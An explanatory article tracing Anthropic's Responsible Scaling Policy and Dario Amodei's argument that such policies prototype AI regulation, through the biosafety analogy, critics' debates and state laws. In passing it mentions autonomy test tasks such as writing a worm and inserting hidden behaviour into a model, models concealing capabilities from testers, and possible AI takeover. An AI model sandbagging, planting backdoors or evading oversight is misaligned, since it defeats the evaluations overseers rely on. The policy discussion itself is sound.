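# Dario Amodei's case for responsible scaling policies as a model for AI regulation

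## 2023: the policy, the biosafety comparison and the speech at Bletchley Park

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of voluntary rules that require stricter safeguards for more dangerous AI capabilities. Amodei devised the policy's central system of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which is modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. In November 2023 he told an international summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation. Since then, American states have begun to require safety frameworks from AI developers, Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, and Amodei now asks for binding rules.

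Before Anthropic, Amodei worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he was vice president of research and helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he traced his departure to the finding that simple algorithms get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks with more computation and data. He said that he and his future co-founders were among the first to take this finding seriously, and that they concluded the technology would matter a great deal and OpenAI's leaders were not taking its safety seriously enough.

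Amodei's policy problem came from the same finding. Overall improvement is smooth enough to forecast, but nobody can predict at what scale a particular skill will appear, and some skills, such as helping to build a biological weapon, are dangerous. At the summit he asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which each new model might turn out to have a new power, such as firing a rocket boost.

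### What Amodei asked of the Senate

Amodei had proposed regulation before Anthropic had a policy of its own. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, given to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, Amodei (2023) said that the quantity of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these figures imply growth of between six- and twentyfold a year. He urged senators to write policy for where the technology would be in two or three years.

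His main worry for that period was biology. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI systems could supply the steps for making a biological weapon that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Systems at the time could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably", and a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that systems would fill in all of them within two or three years. Amodei only outlined the results publicly and offered senators private briefings, so the public case rested on his summary and the extrapolation.

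Amodei recommended securing the supply chain for chips and models, creating a "testing and auditing regime", and funding the science of measurement, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the overseeing agency. The testing regime matters most for his later argument. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had just promised the White House that they would test their models. Amodei wanted legislation to go further by requiring that all new models be tested at regular checkpoints during training and meet a standard before release. He accepted that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that the slowdown might be necessary.

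He was blunter in person, telling senators that "private action is not enough" and that the testers should include third parties and national security experts in government (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He also supported a mechanism for recalling models, since some would pass the tests and later prove unsafe. He had no preference between a new agency and an existing one, but wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called the White House commitments "unspecific and unenforceable", and Amodei did not dispute it. He feared that a regulator without good measurements would become a rubber stamp, and a company could start work on measurement without waiting for Congress.

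### Version 1.0, step by step

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content. A developer who adopts such a policy has to state which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, what protections would contain them, how it will test for them, whether it will pause if the protections are not ready, and how outsiders can check that it is following the policy. ARC Evals expected that voluntary policies would not be enough on their own, but saw value in them because companies could try out tests and procedures at once, and regulators could later draw on the experience and hire the people who had it. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach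 when it published its own policy.

The first version of the policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) limited it to catastrophic risks, meaning harm directly caused by an AI model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy separated the risks of using a model from the risks of possessing one, because a thief could misuse a model that the company had never released. Each level therefore has two sets of safeguards, one for storing the model and one for using it.

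| Level | Trigger | Safeguards for holding the model | Safeguards for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program or a 2018 language model | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, too unreliable to be useful in practice; Anthropic placed Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Published model descriptions, rules on acceptable use, training to refuse harmful requests |
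| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomous capabilities | Security that would probably defeat non-state attackers and impose significant expense on states | Intensive adversarial testing by experts, automated detection of misuse, rapid repair of weaknesses |
| ASL-4 | Undefined; as a first guess, AI as the main source of a major security threat, or replication in the real world | Undefined; perhaps security that makes theft prohibitively costly even for states | Undefined; perhaps positive evidence that the model will not undermine its own safeguards |

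Anthropic measured the ASL-3 misuse trigger against a world with search engines and textbooks but without advanced AI. It excluded other companies' language models from this baseline because each developer could otherwise cite a rival's dangerous model to argue that its own added no risk, and standards would keep falling. A model also counted as ASL-3 if further training costing less than 1% of the original training could bring out the dangerous ability. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore could not keep it at a lower level, since someone who stole the model could cheaply train the refusals away.

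The threshold for autonomy was more exact. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. One task was to write a simple worm that would spread across poorly secured machines on a test network, and another was to insert a hidden behaviour into an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The company called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them substantially.

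The tests had to catch a model before it became dangerous, even though training proceeds in large jumps and good tests take time. Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computation needed to train the same model with older methods. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute.

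Suppose that a model would need ASL-3 safeguards at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the evaluations should trigger a warning from 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests at 99 units, finds nothing, and does not reach the next compute-based test until 396. The warning then comes late but before 600 units, and effective compute could grow by about another half (600 ÷ 396 ≈ 1.5) while the evaluators finish their work. If the buffer were only threefold and the warning threshold still 100 units, the model would need the safeguards at 300 units, before the second test. At the growth rates in Amodei's Senate testimony, a fourfold increase takes roughly six to ten months.

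This arithmetic assumes that danger rises in step with effective compute, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's premise that particular skills arrive unpredictably. It also assumes that testers can elicit everything a model can do. Anthropic conceded that no one could yet put a true upper bound on a model's capabilities, and called the design of such tests a nascent area of research.

If an alarm went off and the next level's security was already in place, Anthropic would activate it and continue training. If not, it would stop training and check whether the alarm was false. If it was, Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay suspended until Anthropic had defined that level and built the security for it. If the model had already reached the next level, staff would lock down its weights, the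 numbers that make up a trained model, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

The pause commitment follows from these steps. Anthropic would stop scaling, or delay release, whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to questions from the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The commitment allowed for an emergency exception from the start, and the company removed the commitment in February 2026.

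Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. A designated officer reported to both bodies every quarter. But the company set the thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests and judged the results. External audits appeared only in the sketch of ASL-4.

### Biosafety levels and the limits of the comparison

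Biosafety levels (BSLs) are four graded sets of precautions for laboratories that handle biological agents. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), BSL-1 is for well-understood agents that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, and researchers work at an open bench in coats and gloves. BSL-2 is for moderate-risk agents, and researchers use a safety cabinet for any procedure that might splash or create an aerosol. BSL-3 is for agents that may spread through the air and kill, and researchers use a safety cabinet for all work. BSL-4 is for life-threatening airborne agents that have no vaccine or treatment. BSL-4 laboratories are airtight and filter their exhaust air, and staff may have to wear full-body suits.

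The biosafety levels come from a manual that two federal health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), have issued since 1984. The foreword to the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes it as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document", but some agencies make adherence to it a condition of certain grants. An institution that takes NIH money for research on recombinant or synthetic genetic material must also follow a separate set of NIH guidelines for all its research of that kind, including projects that NIH does not fund.

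Statute applies only to a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. Laboratories that hold them must register with the government and submit safety and security plans for review, and they face civil penalties for violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) reports 234 registered entities in 2022. It finds no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties beyond that programme, and notes that federal policy and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research.

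Much of the structure carries over to AI. In both systems the precautions accumulate from level to level as the hazard grows. Both also grade the safeguards rather than the pathogen or model. Anthropic specified that "ASL-3", like "BSL-3", refers primarily to a set of measures, though people loosely speak of an "ASL-3 model". (Amodei blurred this distinction in 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that biosafety levels describe how dangerous pathogens are. NIH has a separate scale of risk groups for that.) In both systems, the institution doing the work usually chooses the level. A university assesses a project's risks and decides which biosafety level it needs, much as Anthropic decides which ASL a model needs.

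The biosafety comparison is weakest on when the hazard becomes known. A laboratory that orders a sample of Ebola virus knows what it will receive and can prepare the right facility in advance, whereas an AI developer has to build a model, or a good part of it, to learn what it can do. Anthropic acknowledged this in the policy, writing that the upper levels concerned systems no one had built and that it would be "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore defined ASL-3 in 2023 but left ASL-4 undefined, promising to define it before training a model that reached ASL-3.

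GAO points out that scientists may also know little about a newly discovered biological agent, and that a seemingly harmless one can evolve or be deliberately modified. But the biosafety manual assigns an agent to BSL-4 if it is related to the most dangerous ones and its risk of transmission is unknown, whereas under Anthropic's policy a new model stayed at its current level until a test showed warning signs. The sixfold buffer made that default more cautious but did not reverse it.

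The biosafety comparison has other gaps. Airtight rooms and protective suits already exist, but some of the safeguards for ASL-4 depended on research that had not yet succeeded. A BSL-4 laboratory also tries to keep its pathogens inside the building, while an AI company intends to sell access to its model. Half of Anthropic's framework therefore deals with deployment, on which biosafety levels offer little guidance.

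Biosafety is only a partial precedent for the regulation Amodei proposes. It shows that technical guidance can become binding, first through funding terms and then, for the worst hazards, through law. But this has depended mainly on public money. Frontier AI developers are privately funded, like the laboratories that American biosafety policy mostly does not cover, so guidance for them would need a statute to become binding.

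### The speech at Bletchley Park

In November 2023, Amodei explained the policy to the governments assembled at Bletchley Park for the British government's AI Safety Summit. He began by saying that dangerous skills were unpredictable and that this called for frequent monitoring and a protocol for responding. He described each ASL as an if-then commitment. If a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards were in place.

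His summary differed from the written policy in places. He presented autonomy as a new concern at ASL-4, although low-level autonomy was already one of the two triggers for ASL-3. He also described the safeguards in more absolute terms, saying that a deployed ASL-3 model must never produce information that increases the risk from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even under attack by the world's leading experts. The policy required that experts fail to extract information that could significantly enable a catastrophe, which is a demanding standard but leaves room for judgement.

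He then offered other companies practical lessons, starting with the need for senior executives to be deeply involved. He had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his own time on the policy for three months, writing several drafts from scratch and devising the ASL system, and one co-founder had spent half of theirs on it. He also advised building the safeguards into product and research plans, so that missing a safety deadline would delay training and releases. Anthropic's security, red-teaming and interpretability teams had needed to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. On accountability, he cited the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and a whistleblower policy that the company would adopt before reaching ASL-3.

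He turned to regulation only at the end. He said RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He did not want governments to write Anthropic's text into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. The company expected to learn a lot from carrying it out, and other companies would refine the general idea in their own policies. Meanwhile, governments could take what worked best in these policies and use it to build "testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight".

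The disclaimer addressed an existing concern. On 26 October, days before the summit, METR had revised its explanation of RSPs after readers feared that it was offering them as a good substitute for regulation. A month after the summit, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, repeated the company's position to a Senate forum. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) called RSPs a "prototype and test case" for possible regulation.

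The phrase about testing and auditing came from Amodei's July testimony, in which he had asked Congress for a regime. The speech was consistent with that request, because a company policy could supply tested content for the regime. But a company can try out only part of such a regime on itself. Anthropic could learn whether its tests worked and what its safeguards cost, but not how a government examiner would judge a borderline result or what would happen when a company refused to comply. In July Amodei had wanted both outside testers and enforcement. The speech also set no date for the move from company policy to law, whereas in July he had named 2025 and 2026.

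Amodei argued that other companies should follow because of a "race to the top", his term for competition in which one company's safety practices push others to match them. He had used the phrase in the Senate about the release of Claude 2. The RSP added a mechanism: if a company had to solve a safety problem before it could train its next model, it would have a commercial reason to solve it. If every leading developer accepted the same condition, they would compete to solve it first. At Bletchley he extended the idea to governments, which could build on one another's rules as companies built on one another's policies.

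The mechanism needs the other developers to take part. METR wrote that if they did not, cautious companies might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could, and the policies might even increase the risk. In 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies had "all followed suit" within a few months of Anthropic's policy. That is some evidence that a company can spread a practice by going first, but it does not establish that rivals accepted thresholds as strict as Anthropic's, or that any of them would stop training when a test result required it.

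## Late 2023 to 2024: the first critics and the dispute over California's SB 1047

The first detailed criticism of responsible scaling policies came in October 2023, mostly from people who shared Amodei's fear of catastrophe and thought the policies did too little to prevent it. Three defenders, none of them speaking for Amodei, replied at length that autumn. Evan Hubinger was an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, Paul Christiano had developed the idea at ARC, and Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had been encouraging companies to adopt such policies. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through the marriage.

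### A promise the company could amend

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) welcomed Anthropic's policy but noted that the company could change it with its own board's approval, and said that independent oversight would be better. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos (2023) objected to an exception he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company continue with a dangerous system because a less careful rival might build one first. He argued that this clause destroys the commitment because every developer thinks of itself as the responsible one. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version, for extreme emergencies.

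Christiano answered that a published policy gives outsiders something specific to debate and a point at which to apply pressure. Campos doubted that the pressure would work quickly. Aviation standards had risen over decades, after many crashes, and he knew of no field where weak initial standards had become strong within five years. Karnofsky replied that individual companies usually revise their policies faster than industries revise their standards.

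Anthropic's first major revision gave both sides some support. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October, the company accepted a heavier burden of proof by agreeing to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. But it also relaxed the rule on autonomy. Under the original policy, from thirteen months earlier, a model that passed half of a set of tasks lasting two to eight hours needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under the revision, the ability to do a wide range of such tasks was only a "checkpoint", by which Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so.

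### How much risk is acceptable?

Campos had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. Managers there first set the probability and severity of harm they will accept. They then list the threats, estimate the risk from each, and add protections until the risk falls below the limit. American regulators, for example, require reactor designs to limit serious core damage to less than one event in 10,000 years.

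Anthropic had started from capabilities instead. It wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world on its own, and Campos asked whether this meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Without a figure, nobody could judge whether the threshold was in the right place, or whether an accident was due to bad management or bad luck. He had asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported answers above 1%, some as high as 5%. This was an informal poll of people he knew, so the figures are weak evidence about the risk, but they show how differently informed readers could interpret "unlikely".

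The defenders conceded much of this. Christiano called Anthropic's tests "extremely rough and preliminary" and thought it reasonable to complain that a company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not being responsible. He still believed that the ASL-3 threshold would very probably trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, and that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold. Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but told Campos that they disagreed about something else. He expected governments to enact stronger versions, so his defence of the policies depended on legislation.

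Five months later, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee et al., 2024). They compared Anthropic's policy with guidance that the British government had issued before the Bletchley summit. Four researchers each picked the six of the guidance's 27 practices that they considered indispensable. They then assessed the policy, without scoring it, against the eight practices that at least two of them had picked. They praised the pause commitment and the combination of forecasts with tests, and urged other companies to copy both.

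Their main criticism was that Anthropic's thresholds were too vague and probably too high. In other industries, the most lenient standard tolerates an accident that kills 1,000 people or more once in 10,000 years, and the strictest once in 10 billion. Anthropic's provisional trigger for ASL-4 was that AI had become the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that the risk from AI would equal the risk from everything else, which one estimate put at more than one such disaster per century. ASL-4 safeguards could therefore be delayed until AI was adding about 100 times the risk that the most lenient industry standard allows. The trigger would also rise with the risk from other sources. If the risk of a biological attack without AI rose to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% as well.

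Anderson-Samways and colleagues found gaps in accountability too. Outside the emergency exception, Anthropic had not promised to tell any government when a model crossed a threshold. They also wanted external verification of test results to begin at ASL-3 rather than ASL-4.

The hundredfold figure is uncertain because it combines a provisional trigger with a rough estimate of bioterrorism, and AI developers have no established way to calculate such small probabilities. Even if the figure is wrong, somebody has to decide how much risk the public should bear, and a company can't settle that by trying out tests and safeguards on itself. The researchers thought that a government or industry body should eventually set standard thresholds.

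### Whether tests would catch the danger

Hubinger had written that developers could test capabilities "reliably and robustly" with fine-tuning and careful engineering. A reader objected that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, and that a model connected to other software may do things it can't do alone. Hubinger conceded that his statement was probably too strong, but replied that the gains from such methods had been small compared with those from building larger models, and that a company could restrict access to a model once it became good at correcting its own errors.

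Anderson-Samways and colleagues gave examples of how easily a tester could underestimate a model. Offering a model a $300,000 tip had improved its answers, as had prompting it to reason in steps. A test therefore establishes only the minimum a model can do. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic promised to reassess a model after six months' worth of these improvements had accumulated. It said it counted in months because it had no way to measure their effect.

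A model might also hide what it can do. One commenter on *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that companies would train their systems to seem less dangerous until it was too late to stop them. In his answer, Hubinger distinguished capability tests, which check whether a model could do harm if it tried, from tests of whether it would try. He thought capability tests were enough for early models. For a model that might be able to seize control from humans, he wanted developers to demonstrate a detailed understanding of its inner workings, and to stop scaling until they could.

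A broadly sympathetic contributor to the online discussion *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called Anthropic's policy an "IOU" on the most important questions, which nobody knew how to answer in 2023. If research failed to answer them, the policy would protect people only if Anthropic actually stopped scaling up its models.

### Would the policies delay a law or a pause?

Akash Wasil feared that policymakers would view responsible scaling policies too favourably. He argued that supporters could describe an ideal policy with exact tests and responses while companies published vague ones under the same name. He also objected to ARC portraying people who wanted a moratorium as extreme, because he thought the chance of a moratorium depended partly on whether respected organisations called it realistic. Campos expected companies to lobby for the weak version and thought there would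 be too little time to correct a bad law. He proposed renaming the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and stating on each one that governments should not adopt it as regulation.

Hubinger considered this the real disagreement. He expected companies to make commitments first and governments to turn them into law, because governments are good at dealing with a minority that refuses a standard most of an industry has accepted. He also thought that a modest early law would make later ones easier, and that AI's growing economic effects would keep creating chances to legislate. He described the policies as "pauses done right" because they specified what would start and end a pause. Christiano likewise thought that voluntary policies made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have serious reservations if he believed the opposite. He thought the risk was already large enough for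 a competent state to regulate immediately.

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) went further than either. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, enforced by regulation, on making general AI systems more capable. Since they didn't, he saw conditional pauses as a compromise that people with very different estimates of the risk could accept. He expected company policies to serve as a minimum if the public wanted strict laws, and thought that an industry standard that included a pause would be better than nothing if it didn't.

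Amodei agreed with all three that laws were needed, saying at Bletchley Park that the policies were not a substitute for regulation. He did not join Karnofsky in wishing for a global pause.

### How far the practice spread

Anthropic was the only company with such a policy when Hubinger wrote in October 2023. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year. By July 2024, Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework, and a smaller developer, Magic, had an AGI Readiness Policy. In a letter to a California legislator that month, Anthropic (2024) listed these policies and noted that 16 companies, including Anthropic, had committed at the AI Seoul Summit in May to publish similar frameworks.

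This is what we would expect from Amodei's race to the top, but competition wasn't the only pressure. The British government had published guidance, METR was promoting the idea to developers, and the 16 companies made their promises at an international summit. A promise to publish a framework is also little evidence of how strict it will be.

Amodei's account at the time was less favourable than his later claim that the other companies had quickly followed suit. In a letter he signed in August 2024, Anthropic (2024) told California's governor that some companies still had no policy and others had been vague about theirs. Nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its policy or its test results. Companies had adopted the form of the policy because of competition, and Amodei was now looking to the law to keep them honest and to enforce their policies.

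### What SB 1047 required

Senate Bill 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, prompted both letters. It was the first attempt to turn policies of this kind into legal duties. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times the computation behind any model then in existence. Before training one, a developer would have to write a "safety and security protocol" that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer would have to assess the model and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

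The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered these duties modest in its June analysis, partly because they broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". But a company that broke its RSP answered mainly to its own board, whereas a company that broke the bill's rules would answer to the state's attorney general.

In a letter of 23 July signed by its state policy lead, Anthropic opposed the bill as it stood but offered to support it if legislators made a long list of changes. Anthropic said it had applied its RSP to two major launches and found the policy effective and the burden reasonable. It agreed that every large developer should have a safety protocol, tell the truth about it and have an incentive to make it work. It objected chiefly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue over an inadequate protocol before anything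 had gone wrong.

Under Anthropic's alternative, developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. Until a catastrophe occurred, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If a defect in the protocol had contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that an AI developer, unlike a laptop manufacturer, can train its product to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, so it has a duty to investigate such uses and take reasonable steps against them.

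Anthropic said its first launch under the RSP had exposed many ambiguities in the policy, despite months of drafting. Citing this experience, it argued that officials who had never built a frontier model might well choose the wrong safeguards, and that the law would then lock the industry into them.

Legislators accepted some of the changes:

| Subject | Bill in June | Anthropic's request in July | Bill as passed in August |
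|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Developer decides the contents | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as one factor |
| Enforcement before harm | Civil penalties possible | Only for a missing or ignored protocol, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | Largest penalties only for actual harm or imminent risk, but injunctions for any violation |
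| New state body | Frontier Model Division, under a board | None | A nine-member board, without the division |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Remove | Required |
| Uniform pricing for AI and computing | Required | Remove | Removed |

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also required annual independent audits starting in 2026, while the June version had not required outside certification until 2028.

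### Amodei's verdict and the governor's veto

Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, after the main amendments and a week before the final votes. He concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic was not certain of this, and did not ask Newsom to sign it. He still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, and that badly designed audits would not keep the focus on safety.

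The letter also contains Amodei's fullest account from this period of how to regulate AI. He argued that rapid progress made legislation urgent, because serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, but also made any particular safeguard likely to go out of date. He therefore favoured rules that would require a safety process without dictating its contents. He thought prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense later, perhaps in two to three years. He would have preferred federal action on national security but doubted that Congress would act in time.

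Anthropic said any such law needed three things: transparency about safety practices, incentives to make those practices effective, and as little collateral burden as possible. Amodei warned that transparency alone would let a company declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. He suggested liability, insurance rules or private regulators as stronger incentives.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic's. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out models by cost and computation, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Yet he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, with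 enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

His first objection is relevant to the prototype claim, because an RSP bases its safeguards on what a model can do. The bill used size only to decide which developers had to assess their models. Unlike a company writing rules for itself, legislators who based a law purely on capabilities would need another way to decide who must run expensive tests.

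### Did the letters contradict the prototype claim?

The case against Anthropic's position starts with Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023, in which he asked for a mandatory standard that models would have to meet before release. When California's legislature produced a bill with tests, audits and penalties, Anthropic asked it not to enforce the contents of any safety protocol until people had been harmed. An RSP is meant to stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, and a lawsuit after thousands of deaths does not do that. The damages might also exceed anything the company could pay. Anthropic presented developers' freedom to leave catastrophic risks they doubted unguarded, at their own peril, as an advantage of its approach.

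Amodei had already said at Bletchley that he did not want governments to copy the RSP into law. The RSP was a prototype, meant to expose faults, and Anthropic reported in its July letter that it had found some. The company still wanted the law to require every large developer to have a protocol and follow it, which would have ended the voluntary system.

The letters fit the Bletchley speech better than the testimony. Amodei had always treated the RSP as a draft, but in 2023 he wanted a mandatory standard in force by 2025 or 2026. In August 2024 he said prescriptive rules were two to three years away. His August letter was still more accommodating than the one his company had sent in July, because he thought a bill that still banned unreasonably risky releases was probably worth having. Anthropic was harsher in 2025, when it endorsed a successor bill and wrote that "prescriptive technical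 mandates" had plagued SB 1047.

### The case for targeted regulation

Anthropic's public language had already become more cautious by the autumn of 2024. At Bletchley, Amodei had called responsible scaling policies a prototype for regulation. In the October revision of its own policy, Anthropic said it hoped the policy would be a prototype for other companies and "potentially" inform regulators about best practices.

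Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October, was more insistent about timing, urging governments to act within eighteen months, by the end of April 2026. It argued that delay would not spare the industry from regulation. Governments that waited might legislate in haste, and their rules could hold back progress without preventing harm. It argued that narrow rules made in advance could reduce the risks and preserve most of the benefits. Its proposed principles were close to those in Amodei's letter to Newsom: transparency, incentives for better safety practices, and simplicity.

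## 2025 to early 2026: states require safety frameworks and Anthropic drops its pause commitment

### The first use of ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, required them once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Since the 2024 revision, the policy had also required them when doubt remained about whether a model could do this.

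The model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May. In one small trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed it.

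In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

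The main safeguard on use was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users type and what Claude writes, and block dangerous content. Anthropic supplemented them with slower monitoring, rewards for people who reported ways around the safeguards, and special access for vetted users. The security standard was meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking campaigns from stealing the model's weights. It did not cover states that singled out Anthropic. In the policy, Anthropic expected security work to occupy 5 to 10% of its employees, and it later called the overall cost of ASL-3 reasonable.

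This episode is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can work. Anthropic accepted a burden because of a danger it could not confirm, and it says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers. But the safeguards were ready when the model was, so the episode did not test whether the company would stop if they were not.

Anthropic had also loosened its obligations that spring. In March it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built a model at the current one. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the security standard, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards on a public model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through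 theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made it while facing its own deadline to meet the standard.

### What entered law

While Anthropic was preparing these safeguards, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* op-ed in June 2025. He called it too blunt because AI was changing too fast for anyone to lock in policy for a decade. He argued that blocking state laws without passing a federal one would leave the public with neither state nor federal protection.

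Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Developers of the most powerful models would have to publish how they test for serious risks and what they do to reduce them. This was less than the mandatory testing he had sought in 2023. The standard could later preempt, or displace, state laws. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1, but Congress did not adopt the standard.

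California enacted a law close to Amodei's proposal on 29 September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed Senator Wiener's SB 53. Newsom had vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, exactly a year earlier. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed a ban, passed by the legislature in June, on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

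The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Anthropic signed the code, which is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

| | Publication | Incident reports | Safeguards | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer chooses them and must follow its own framework | Common capability thresholds, compulsory outside audits, a duty to pause |
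| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Safety framework | Within 72 hours | The developer chooses them | The same |
| EU code of practice | Full framework goes to regulators; the public may get a summary | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer sets its own limits on risk, but may proceed only if the risk is acceptable; outside evaluation in most cases | Common capability thresholds, full publication |

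The two state laws adopted the form of a scaling policy, including the idea that a developer should define its own thresholds and say what it will do when a model reaches them. They did not adopt any particular threshold or safeguard. Only the European code includes something like the pause commitment, and even there the company decides which risks are acceptable.

Anthropic says that voluntary standards, including its own, helped inform all three sets of rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, goes further and calls such frameworks a foundation for the rules. On this evidence, the policy was much more a prototype for transparency laws than for the "testing and auditing regimes" that Amodei had described at Bletchley Park.

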